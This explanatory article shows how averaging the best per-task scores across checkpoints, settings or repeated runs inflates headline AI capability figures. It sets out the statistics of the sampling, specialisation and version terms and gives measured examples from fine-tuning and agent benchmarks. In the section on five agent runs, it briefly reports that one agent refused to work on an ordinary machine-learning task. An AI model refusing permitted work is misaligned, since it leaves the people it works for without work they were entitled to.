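# Aggregate capability scores built from separate evaluation runs

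## Aggregate scores and the separate runs behind them

An aggregate capability score is a single number, usually an average, that summarises how well an AI model performs across many tests. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. The results behind a score may come from different days, different software around the model and different stages of its training, and somebody has to decide which to count. If they count the best result for each test, the average can differ from the score of every version and setup that was tested.

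### What goes into a test result

The smallest unit is one problem, such as an exam question or a fault in a program that the model has to repair. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this unit a "test item" and a single attempt at it a "trial". A task is a set of problems with its own score, such as the share of 200 algebra questions that the model answers correctly. A benchmark is a collection of problems, with rules for marking them, that different people can use to test different models. It may contain one task or dozens. A run is one pass of a model through a set of problems.

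What counts as "a model" is less obvious. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over a long period, and developers save copies along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint or snapshot, works as a model in its own right. Developers test several of them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the developer Anthropic as saying that the 1,000 transcripts sampled to check its dangerous-capability tests came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

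A checkpoint's score on a task depends on the elicitation settings, which are everything the tester chooses at test time to draw out performance: the wording of the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, and the scaffold. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps (some sources call it a harness). The settings also include the company that serves the model, because two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to the network's guide. A configuration is one checkpoint with one fixed set of elicitation settings.

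Test settings can decide which model ranks first. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compares 12 models on multiple-choice benchmarks under 26 sets of test settings, and argues that each is one that a practitioner uses and would defend. The model gemma4-31b came first under 16 of them and qwen3-14b under 8. Excluding two sets that a reader might consider illegitimate for chat models would shrink the effect, as the paper concedes, but each of the two models would still come first under some settings.

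### The grid

It helps to lay the results out as a grid. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, write s_ij for the score of model i on task j, and observe that benchmarks which combine numerical scores in most cases take the plain mean along a row:

mean score of row i = (s_i1 + s_i2 + … + s_in) / n

Each row has to be a configuration. "Model" is too coarse a label, since a single product name can cover many rows. The invented grid below has three checkpoints from one training run, all tested on three tasks at the same elicitation settings. The developer released checkpoint 3.

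| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 66 | 54 | 69 | 63 |
| Checkpoint 3 (released) | 62 | 58 | 63 | 61 |
| Best in each column | 70 | 58 | 69 | 65.7 |

Each of the first three means is a single-configuration score, meaning that all its task scores come from the same configuration. The bottom row gives a composite peak score, which uses each task's highest score from any configuration or run. The highest scores came from checkpoint 1 for task A, checkpoint 3 for task B and checkpoint 2 for task C. The composite score of 65.7 is 2.7 points higher than the best checkpoint's mean and 4.7 points higher than the mean of the checkpoint that customers can use.

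Which of those two gaps matters depends on the reference configuration, which is the configuration the headline figure is meant to describe. This is usually the released model at stated settings. The overstatement is the composite peak score minus the reference configuration's average score over many repeats. If checkpoint 3 would average 61, the overstatement is 4.7 points. In real data, those points are a mixture of luck, true differences in what the checkpoints are good at, and the gap between the best checkpoint and the released one.

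Each score in the bottom row is a real measurement, including the 70 on task A. The error, if there is one, is reading the three scores as though they belonged to the same thing.

Aggregate scores are also comparable only if the benchmarks behind them stay the same. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, took the scores of some 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, and recomputed the average for every possible choice of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one of the 70 combinations. A benchmark can also change its contents while keeping its name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, gives this as one possible reason why its scores differ from those of the developer OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions one version of the benchmark with 180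 problems and a later one with 290.

Some aggregates are not plain means. Zhang and Hardt give the example of HELM, a benchmark that compares two models by how often one ranks above the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index is even further from an average. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes its method as a statistical fit that estimates each model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty and its power to separate strong models from weak ones. The fit can use an incomplete grid of models' benchmark scores, some of which come from outside reports. This is useful because real grids have many empty cells, but it does not resolve which configuration each score describes.

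### Three ways to pick the best

People use "best score" for at least three different choices, and the same data can give three different numbers.

The mildest choice is to pick one configuration for all tasks and report its whole row. In the example, that means reporting checkpoint 2's score of 63. This score belongs to a single real checkpoint, and anyone with access to it can repeat the test. But the score can still overstate the model's ability. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that 27 private variants of Meta's Llama-4 were tested before launch on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of rival models, and that only the top scorer's result became public. The top score among 27 variants was probably due in part to luck, and it is of little use to customers who receive a different variant.

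Reporting a whole row of scores at least shows the trade-offs in it. eBay found one such trade-off when it trained its own language models. *LiLiuM* (2024) reports that the checkpoint with the best results on English benchmarks did not do well in most other languages, and was slightly worse on average across all languages than the final checkpoint.

A bolder choice is to pick the best configuration separately for each task, or for each subgroup such as a language or a school subject. This produces the 65.7. Researchers who work on multilingual models have long been familiar with this practice, because their "tasks" are often the same exercise in different languages and their "configurations" are checkpoints from one run. In *Free Lunch*, Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023) trained a multilingual model on English examples of named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations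 in a text) and tested it in many other languages. The last checkpoint averaged 47.1. Choosing a checkpoint for each language separately raised the average to 51.0. They note in a footnote that achieving the higher number in practice may require keeping as many models as there are saved checkpoints, since the best checkpoint can differ between languages.

Their 51.0 is a more careful figure than a composite peak score because they chose each checkpoint on one set of examples and measured it on another. A lucky result in the first set therefore could not inflate the reported average. A composite peak score uses the same results both to choose checkpoints and to report their performance.

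Combining the best scores from different checkpoints is legitimate if the result is labeled honestly. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) found in *Don't Use English Dev* that accuracy in Spanish and Japanese varied by several points within one training run. They recommended reporting the best-checkpoint-per-language result as an "oracle" score, an upper bound, alongside the ordinary score. A user might also want to keep a separate checkpoint for each language, in which case the combined score describes the system they use. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025) tests a low-compute way to choose such checkpoints for 36 languages. In safety assessments, reporting a high score can be the cautious choice, which is why Anthropic reports the highest score across snapshots.

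The most generous way to combine runs is to count a problem as solved if any attempt, run or configuration solved it. The solved-at-least-once score is the share of problems that count as solved. When all the attempts use the same configuration, researchers usually write the score as pass@N, where N is the number of attempts.

The grid above does not contain enough information to compute this score. Suppose each task has 100 problems. On task A, the 70 problems that checkpoint 1 solved and the 66 that checkpoint 2 solved might be nearly the same, or together they might cover all 100. The solved-at-least-once score for the three checkpoints could be anywhere from 65.7 to 100, and computing it would require a grid with a column for every problem.

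Picking the better run for each problem can give a higher score than picking the better run for the whole task. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems, one through the web app and one through the API on Epoch's own scaffold. Each run solved six problems, or 13%, so picking the better run for the whole task still gives 13%. But each run solved two problems that the other missed, so counting every problem solved at least once gives eight, or 17%.

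The gap between the best single run and the pooled score grows with more runs, and more varied ones. The best single run that Epoch AI had seen by October 2025 scored 29% on the 290 easier FrontierMath problems. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pools 127 runs of models from several developers and finds that models had solved 165 of these problems, or 57%, at least once. According to Epoch, the 29% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to use a model on problems of this kind, and the 57% is a hint about what later models might solve reliably. It would be a mistake to quote the 57% as the ability of any model that existed at the time.

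### Why "the same run" is the wrong test

Requiring all the scores in an average to come from the same run would leave most of the problem with aggregate scores unsolved.

Many benchmarks test each task independently. A model's answers to the algebra questions don't affect its results on the coding problems, so the tester can run the two sets a week apart. As long as the checkpoint, settings and marking stay the same, the mean of the two scores is as good a single-configuration score as one from a single session. Separate runs are also good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to start with small runs on part of the data and, when they find a bug, to consider whether to rerun the affected portions.

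Whether a repeated run distorts the average depends on why the tester repeated it and what happens to the old result. The average remains valid if the tester repeats every task that a bug affected and replaces the old scores whether they rise or fall. If the tester instead repeats the tasks with disappointing scores and keeps the higher of the two results, the average becomes a composite peak score, even though the configuration never changed. The distinction is not always clear, because testers tend to look for bugs where a result seems too low, and the guide tells them to read the transcripts of failed runs in particular. Even well-meant repairs may therefore raise scores more often than they lower them.

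Scores from the same run can also differ, because a run can include ten attempts at every problem and the tester then needs a rule for combining them: the mean over attempts, the majority answer, or credit for any success. According to the guide, this choice affects what the evaluation measures. In Epoch's October 2025 experiment, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems with one attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts, with the same checkpoint and settings throughout. Equal scores can also mislead. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% on the hardest tier for both GPT-5.4 Pro and the standard GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" effort setting, but the standard model's figure counts problems solved at least once in ten runs.

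The marking rule needs the same care. *Rollout Cards* (2026) takes a fixed set of submissions to MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, and changes only the definition of a pass. When only a gold medal counts, the pass rate drops from 34.2% to 13.3%. On long tasks, evaluators also have to decide what counts as an attempt, for instance whether a model that submits nothing has failed or is excluded from the calculation.

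The configuration, the marking and the rule for combining repeats should therefore stay fixed across the tasks. A tester can only show that they did by writing them down, and the guide calls for a record of the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all the settings. Epoch's 32 runs of GPT-5 show why this record matters. Epoch meant to run them at high reasoning effort, but a bug in its software ran them at medium. The runs still belong together because the same error affected all of them, but they belong in the row for GPT-5 at medium effort. Anyone who had filed them under "high" would have mixed two configurations without knowing it.

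## How choosing the best score on each task raises the average

In a table of scores with one row per configuration, the average of the best scores on each task is never lower than the average of any single row, and is almost always higher. Estimating how much of the increase is due to luck requires some statistics.

### The inequality

Write s(c,t) for the score of configuration c on task t, and suppose the tester ran every configuration on all n tasks. Take any one configuration. On each task, the highest score in the column is at least as high as this configuration's score, since its score is one of the candidates. The same relation holds after averaging over tasks, so the composite peak score is at least as high as this configuration's mean. The argument works for every configuration, including the one with the highest mean:

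mean over t of [max over c of s(c,t)] ≥ max over c of [mean over t of s(c,t)]

The gap between the two sides is the average amount by which the configuration with the highest mean falls short of the top score on each task. A shortfall can't be negative, so the two sides are equal only when one configuration is best, or tied for best, on every task. In the earlier three-checkpoint grid, checkpoint 2 fell 4 points short on each of two tasks and had the top score on the third, which gives the gap of 2.7 points.

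The average of the best scores on each task rarely equals the average of the best single configuration, because that configuration would have to come top on every task. If five configurations are equally good and luck alone decides which comes top on each of ten tasks, the chance that the same one comes top on all ten is about one in two million.

The inequality is guaranteed only when the grid is complete, meaning that every checkpoint has a score on every task. An early checkpoint tested only on the two easiest tasks might have a higher mean than the composite over all ten, because the two averages cover different tasks.

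The argument holds for the plain mean and for any other aggregate that never falls when a task score rises, such as a weighted average with positive weights, a median, a minimum, or a count of tasks above a pass mark. With some of these, the composite can more easily tie with the best single checkpoint. In the three-checkpoint grid, for example, the lowest composite score is 58, which is also checkpoint 3's lowest score, so a developer who reported only the minimum would gain nothing by choosing the best score on each task.

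### Time horizons and other fitted measures

Headline figures that come from fitting a curve to the results need a separate check. The best known is the time horizon published by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It measures a model's ability on software tasks by how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, formally define the 50% horizon using a model's success curve, which gives the model's chance of solving a randomly drawn task that takes humans a given time. They assume that this chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50%. This horizon meets the condition because a model that does better on every task has a higher curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length.

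The published figure is an estimate of that quantity, and the estimate can behave differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, turns each result into a pass or a fail and then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model in its data, to count every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although the altered results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

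A steep curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A few stray failures on easy tasks therefore make the curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve for longer tasks. Without the stray failures, the curve steepens and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. In an earlier METR note (2026) on the limits of time horizons, one of the original paper's main authors describes the reverse case, in which better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

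Picking the best result on each task would remove stray failures in the same way, so a composite time horizon could be lower than that of the best single configuration. METR did not pool configurations in its test, and it found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task suite. For most models, the composite time horizon is probably still higher, but this isn't guaranteed.

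Fixing the slope in advance restores the guarantee. With β fixed, the best-fitting h makes the curve's predicted number of successes, after weighting, equal the number the model achieved. One more success raises the number achieved, so h must rise to match it. A single slope for all models also gave the best predictions of held-out results when METR compared ways of fitting the curve, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. But both estimate the common slope from the data rather than fixing it in advance, so a change in one model's results still moves the slope a little.

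The Epoch Capabilities Index is a similar case. If each benchmark's difficulty and its power to separate models were fixed, a higher score could not lower a model's estimated capability. But Epoch estimates both along with the models' capabilities, so a higher score can also make a benchmark look easier, which reduces the credit for doing well on it. The inequality is therefore certain for averages but only likely for fitted indices. The rest of the analysis concerns averages.

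### Three parts of the overstatement

The scores so far have been measured scores, which reflect both real differences and luck. The true score, m(c,t), is the average that configuration c would get on task t over unlimited repeats. A measured score is the true score plus an error that averages zero. The expected composite is the composite peak score averaged over all possible values of the errors.

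The expected composite minus the reference configuration's true mean is then the sum of three differences:

- **Sampling term:** the expected composite, minus the mean over tasks of the highest true score on each task.
- **Specialisation term:** the mean over tasks of the highest true score on each task, minus the true mean of the best single configuration.
- **Version term:** the true mean of the best single configuration, minus the true mean of the reference configuration.

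Each intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is exact. None of the terms can be negative. For the sampling term, the highest measured score on a task is at least the measured score of the configuration that is truly best on it, which on average equals that configuration's true score. The specialisation term is the gap in the inequality above, calculated with true scores instead of measured ones. The version term can't be negative because the reference configuration is one of the candidates for best.

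This invented example has two configurations, and the developer released the one called Q. The first three rows show true scores. Measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

| | Task A | Task B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration P | 64 | 56 | 60 |
| Configuration Q (released) | 58 | 60 | 59 |
| Higher true score | 64 | 60 | 62 |
| Higher measured score, on average | 64.3 | 60.6 | 62.4 |

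The sampling term (0.4 points), the specialisation term (2 points) and the version term (1 point) together overstate Q's score by 3.4 points. Only the sampling term is illusory, because someone who could use P for task A and Q for task B would really get 62, and someone with access to P alone would get 60.

The share of the overstatement that comes from sampling error can vary widely. If a tester runs one checkpoint five times at the same settings and keeps the best result on each task, all five runs have the same true scores, so the whole overstatement is sampling error. If a tester instead repeats every test until the errors are negligible, the sampling term disappears and the other two terms don't change. A single grid with one measurement per cell can't show which situation applies, because a score of 70 could come from a good checkpoint or a lucky run.

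The version term is negative if the released model is better than every version in the pool. This can happen when a developer pools scores from three early checkpoints and releases a fourth that nobody tested on the full set. A composite peak score can understate such a model.

Researchers who study how to choose among algorithms, which they call "solvers", draw nearly the same distinctions. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) defines the "virtual best solver" as an imaginary selector that always picks the algorithm with the best expected performance on the problem at hand, and the "single best solver" as the one algorithm that does best on average. According to *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), the gap between them indicates the most that anyone could gain by choosing an algorithm for each problem. This gap corresponds to the specialisation term, with problems in place of tasks.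 People usually measure the virtual best solver by running every solver once on a problem and reporting the best result. This adds a sampling term because, as Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown point out in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, the reported result is biased towards better performance.

### The optimizer's curse

The sampling term is an example of a general effect that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes for business decisions. A firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, because a project is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high.

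Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in two steps. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

pick's estimate − pick's true value ≥ pick's estimate − best's true value ≥ best's estimate − best's true value

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the right-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last difference is an estimation error that averages zero, so the average disappointment, on the left, is at least zero.

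The average of the middle difference is the sampling term for one task. It is easy to confuse with the disappointment on the left, but the two can differ greatly. Smith and Winkler's example has three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the estimates apart. They originally put the expected disappointment at 0.22 standard deviations, but in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) they traced that figure to an error in their simulation and replaced it with 0.54. The withdrawn 0.22 happens to match the sampling term. The other 0.32 comes from choosing the wrong option, since the highest estimate belongs to the truly best option only 73% of the time.

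A user who deploys the top-scoring checkpoint for each task loses the full 0.54. The loss from wrong choices also remains when a tester scores the chosen checkpoints on fresh examples, as Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš did. The average then tends to equal or fall slightly below the mean of the highest true scores.

### How large the sampling term can be

The sampling term is largest when the candidates are equally good. Each measured score is a true score plus an error, so the highest measured score cannot exceed the highest true score plus the largest error, and it equals that total when the true scores are equal. Real differences between candidates therefore shrink the sampling term. In the example with P and Q it was 0.4 points, whereas two equally good configurations would have given 1.9 or 2.0. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) studies the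 same quantity, the expected maximum of several noisy values minus the largest noise-free value, and calls it the "selection premium".

For k equally good configurations with normal errors, the sampling term on one task is

σ × √(1 − ρ) × e(k)

where σ is the standard deviation of each measured score, ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two configurations, and e(k) is the average of the largest of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Smith and Winkler's table, which Ben-Haim reproduces, gives e(2) = 0.56, e(3) = 0.85, e(5) = 1.16 and e(10) = 1.54.

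The square root comes from splitting each error into two pieces. One piece, with variance ρσ², is the same for all configurations, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest, and it averages zero. The other piece, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², is independent for each configuration, and only this piece biases the highest score upward. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the estimates are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one is too high. If they always move together, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears.

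When configurations answer the same questions, their errors are positively correlated (ρ > 0), because an easy set of questions raises all their scores at once. Suppose a task's 200 questions are drawn at random from a large pool, and every configuration would answer 60% of the pool correctly. The standard error σ of each score is then √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The table gives the resulting sampling term in percentage points.

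| Configurations | e(k) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 |

Choosing the best of five configurations on each task therefore raises the average by 4.0 points if their errors are independent and by 2.8 if the correlation between errors is 0.5. Going from five to ten configurations adds less than the first five did, because e(k) grows more slowly as k increases.

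When the configurations are near-copies of each other, with the same chance of success on any given question, ρ depends on how much luck affects each answer. If the model always solves the same 120 of the 200 questions and never solves the rest, all the configurations get the same score, ρ is 1 and picking the highest adds nothing. If it has a 60% chance of solving each question, ρ is 0 and picking the highest adds the full 4.0 points. Real questions fall somewhere in between. For near-copies, σ√(1 − ρ) is how much one configuration's score would vary between runs on the same 200 questions, so a tester can estimate it from repeated runs without knowing ρ.

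For configurations that differ more, whether an advantage counts as specialisation or sampling luck depends on what "true score" means. One checkpoint may happen to do better on these 200 questions without being better at algebra in general. Its advantage persists every time the same questions are rerun, but disappears on new ones. This is specialisation if the true score refers to this fixed set, and sampling luck if it refers to all questions of the kind. Readers of a capability score usually care about general ability, so reruns alone measure only part of the luck that matters to them.

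### Why more tasks do not help

Averaging a single configuration's scores across tasks reduces the effect of luck, because scores that are too high on some tasks offset scores that are too low on others. With ten tasks like the one above and independent errors, the standard error of the mean falls from 3.5 points to 1.1, and with a hundred tasks it falls to 0.35.

Picking the maximum score on each task removes the low errors, leaving each task with an expected bias of 4.0 points. The composite therefore has the same expected bias whether it averages ten tasks or a hundred. Adding tasks makes it more stable around a value that is 4.0 points too high. A narrow error bar around a composite peak score doesn't rule out this bias, because a conventional standard error measures only scatter.

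With the same grid and number of runs, picking one configuration for all the tasks raises the average less than picking one for each task, because the tester makes one choice instead of ten or a hundred. Over ten tasks, the tester compares five means, each with a standard error of 1.1 points, and choosing the highest adds 1.16 × 1.1, or about 1.3 points. Over a hundred tasks, it adds about 0.4 points.

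Less noise within each task reduces the bias in a composite. Quadrupling the questions per task from 200 to 800 halves σ, which cuts the bias from 4.0 points to 2.0. Averaging repeated runs before picking the best score also reduces the part of the noise that varies from run to run.

The bias therefore depends heavily on how a benchmark divides its questions into tasks. With 2,000 questions, five equally good configurations at 60% accuracy, and independent errors, picking the best configuration once for the whole benchmark gives a bias of 1.3 points. Picking the best on each of ten 200-question tasks gives 4.0 points, and on each of a hundred 20-question tasks roughly 13, though the normal approximation is coarse for tasks that small. If every question is its own task, the composite becomes the share of questions that at least one configuration solved. A composite over many small subject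 or language categories deserves more suspicion than one over a few large tests.

### Selection bias in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when choosing settings for their programs. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied programs that sort examples into two classes. People usually choose the settings for such programs by trying many values and keeping those with the lowest error on a limited sample. Cawley and Talbot argue that people worry too much about whether the error estimate is right on average and too little about how noisy it is. Even if the estimate is unbiased for each individual setting, it can be too optimistic for the setting that is chosen.

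They measured the optimism by comparing two procedures on 13 standard datasets. In the first, they chose the settings once using all the data, then estimated the error rate by repeatedly splitting the same data into training and test parts. In the second, they chose the settings afresh within each split, using only the training part. Although there were only two settings to choose, the first procedure gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them, and in many cases it was as large as the typical gap between competing methods. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use the term "same-item optimism" for the corresponding effect of selecting a language-model checkpoint and scoring it on the same questions.

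These biases come from choosing once per dataset, as when a developer picks one configuration for a whole benchmark. Building a composite peak score means choosing again on every task. The sizes of these biases don't carry over directly to language models, because the test noise and number of candidates are different.

The bias can distort rankings even when everyone selects in the same way, because it may not affect every method equally. Cawley and Talbot tested for this with another shortcut then in wide use, in which researchers choose settings on the first five splits of the data and apply the median values to every split. When they compared two classifiers, the shortcut favoured one by a statistically significant margin on five of the 13 datasets. In a further experiment they varied how noisy the selection step was, and found that the shortcut inflated a classifier's score most when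 its selection was least reliable.

The formula for the sampling term implies the same for composite scores. The bias grows with σ and k, so a developer with noisier tests or more saved checkpoints gains more. Suppose two developers have equally good models that score 60% on tasks of 200 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints' errors. If one developer picks the best of ten checkpoints on each task and the other picks the best of two, the first will appear to lead by about 2.4 points, however many tasks they average over.

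## Chance differences between runs and checkpoints

The invented examples so far assume values for test noise and for how similar checkpoints are. Several research groups have measured these on real models. The most direct evidence comes from small fine-tuned models, where choosing the checkpoint with the best test score barely improved performance on new questions.

### Checkpoints from one training run

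Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Chang and colleagues studied 75 fine-tuning runs on models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, covering 24 combinations of model, data and training method. Most combinations had three runs that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. Each run saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end, giving 10, 11 or 31 candidates. Each run was tested on either school mathematics (1,319 questions), harder mathematics (500) or common-sense reasoning (4,000).

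On the full test, a run's best checkpoint scored an average of 0.97 points higher than its final checkpoint, which a developer would keep by default. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst, but that gap overstates what a developer could gain by choosing a checkpoint, because it includes weak early ones.

To find out how much of such a gain is luck, they used a split-half design:

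1. Split the test questions at random into two halves.
2. Find the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the first half.
3. Compare that checkpoint with the final one, first on the half used to choose it and then on the other half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat for 200 random splits, and average the results.

The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other half. The average difference between the two gains was 1.29 points (95% interval 1.01 to 1.59). The interval for the 0.05-point gain runs from −0.22 to 0.34, so choosing a checkpoint may have brought a small real gain or a small loss. These intervals come from randomly resampling the 24 setups 20,000 times, keeping all runs of a setup together, and recomputing the averages.

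The 1.29 points correspond to the disappointment in the optimizer's curse, which on average is at least as large as the sampling term.

The 0.97-point gain on the full test is also consistent with luck. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so a 1.33-point gain that was entirely luck should fall to about 0.94 on a test twice as long, while a real gain would stay the same.

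The chance differences came from which questions were on the tests, so rerunning the tests would not have exposed them. Because the models answered greedily, always taking the most likely next word, a second run on the same questions would give nearly the same answers.

Using separate questions to choose the checkpoint didn't produce a clear gain either. In a slightly larger set of 81 runs, Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on about 300 validation examples and then scored it on the test. It did 0.01 points worse than the final checkpoint, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.24. In the mathematics runs, choosing on only 32 examples gave an estimated loss of 0.31 points compared with keeping the final checkpoint, and choosing on the full validation set gave a difference of about zero.

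It is unclear how far this carries over to large commercial models. Sixty of the 75 runs were on mathematics, the training sets had about 3,000 examples or fewer, and the split-half analysis was done after the fact. The learning rate also fell steadily during training, which probably made the late checkpoints very similar. Checkpoints from different stages of a large developer's training could have real differences that these runs lacked.

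### Five runs of the same agent

The clearest measurement for an aggregate over several tasks comes from *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that publishes both the average and the best of repeated runs. *1GC-7RC* gave seven coding agents seven machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images or forecasting electricity data. The agent had to write and run the code to train a model on one graphics card within 40 to 120 minutes. Each agent tried each task five times, for a total of 245 runs.

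The aggregate is the average improvement over a simple baseline program. For a task where higher scores are better, the improvement is

(agent's score − baseline score) / baseline score

with the sign reversed where lower is better. An aggregate of 0.302 therefore means that the agent beat the baseline by 30.2% on average. Kampa and colleagues base their main comparison on each agent's mean score per task, and give a second aggregate in an appendix that uses its best run on each task. The second aggregate is a composite peak score. The table compares them.

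| Model | From mean scores | From best runs | Increase | Rank by mean | Rank by best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.302 | 0.325 | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.293 | 0.320 | 9% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.287 | 0.325 | 13% | 3 | 2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.281 | 0.315 | 12% | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.233 | 0.292 | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.190 | 0.257 | 35% | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.188 | 0.273 | 45% | 7 | 6 |

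Each agent used the same model, software and prompt in all five runs, so none of the increase comes from specialisation or a better version. All of it is an estimate of the sampling term for five tries.

The increase was largest for the weakest and least consistent agents. About four-fifths of Qwen 3.6+'s increase came from the two image tasks, where its runs varied most. The formula for the expected maximum, applied to the reported standard deviations, predicts the increases fairly well. It gives 0.023 for Opus 4.7, which matches the actual increase, and about 0.10 for Qwen 3.6+, whose actual increase was 0.085. The estimate for Qwen is probably too high because much of the variation came from very bad runs, which increase the standard deviation without raising the best score.

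Using best runs instead of averages changed the order in two places, with GPT 5.5 overtaking Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6+ overtaking Kimi K2.5. It also reduced Opus 4.7's lead over GPT 5.5 from 0.015 to less than 0.00001. The changes on individual tasks were bigger, and four of the seven tasks had a different winner. On the forecasting task, Kimi K2.6's average was slightly worse than the baseline, but its best run was the best by any agent.

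Six of the 245 runs produced no valid score. In three, the agent saved its model in a format the scoring program couldn't load. Opus 4.7 refused to work in one run, and Qwen 3.6+ had two failures caused by its own code. Kampa and colleagues report these failures but leave them out of the averages, so the mean column shows how well an agent does only in runs that produced a valid score. If a failed run counted as no improvement over the baseline, Opus 4.7 would drop to 0.273 and GPT 5.5, which had no failures, would lead with 0.287. Best-run scores hide failures even more, because an agent needs only one good run out of five to score well.

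Some selection probably also took place inside each run. The scoring software picks the best checkpoint the agent saved, and on four tasks the official score comes from validation data, which developers normally use for tuning. This would raise the scores in both columns.

A similar mixture of averages and maximums once reversed a published comparison on *Atari 100k*, a test of how well a program learns video games from a limited amount of play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that some researchers had reported results at the end of training, while others had used procedures that involved taking a maximum. The choice of procedure changed the scores by more than the real difference between the methods. A method called CURL had appeared to beat one called DER, but when both were tested the same way, the evidence strongly favoured DER.

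### How noisy other tests are

Agents' test scores vary a lot between runs even when the agent has not changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software faults, using three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. They warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may therefore be noise.

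An average score can be stable across runs even when results on individual scenarios vary much more. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent whose overall quality index had a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of only 0.94. Picking the best of five such runs would add about 1.1 points. But of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Since each mixed scenario had between one and four passes, the average pass rate must have been between 57% and 87%. Counting a scenario as passed if the agent passed it in any run raises the rate to 97% (31 of 32), a gain of 10 to 40 percentage points.

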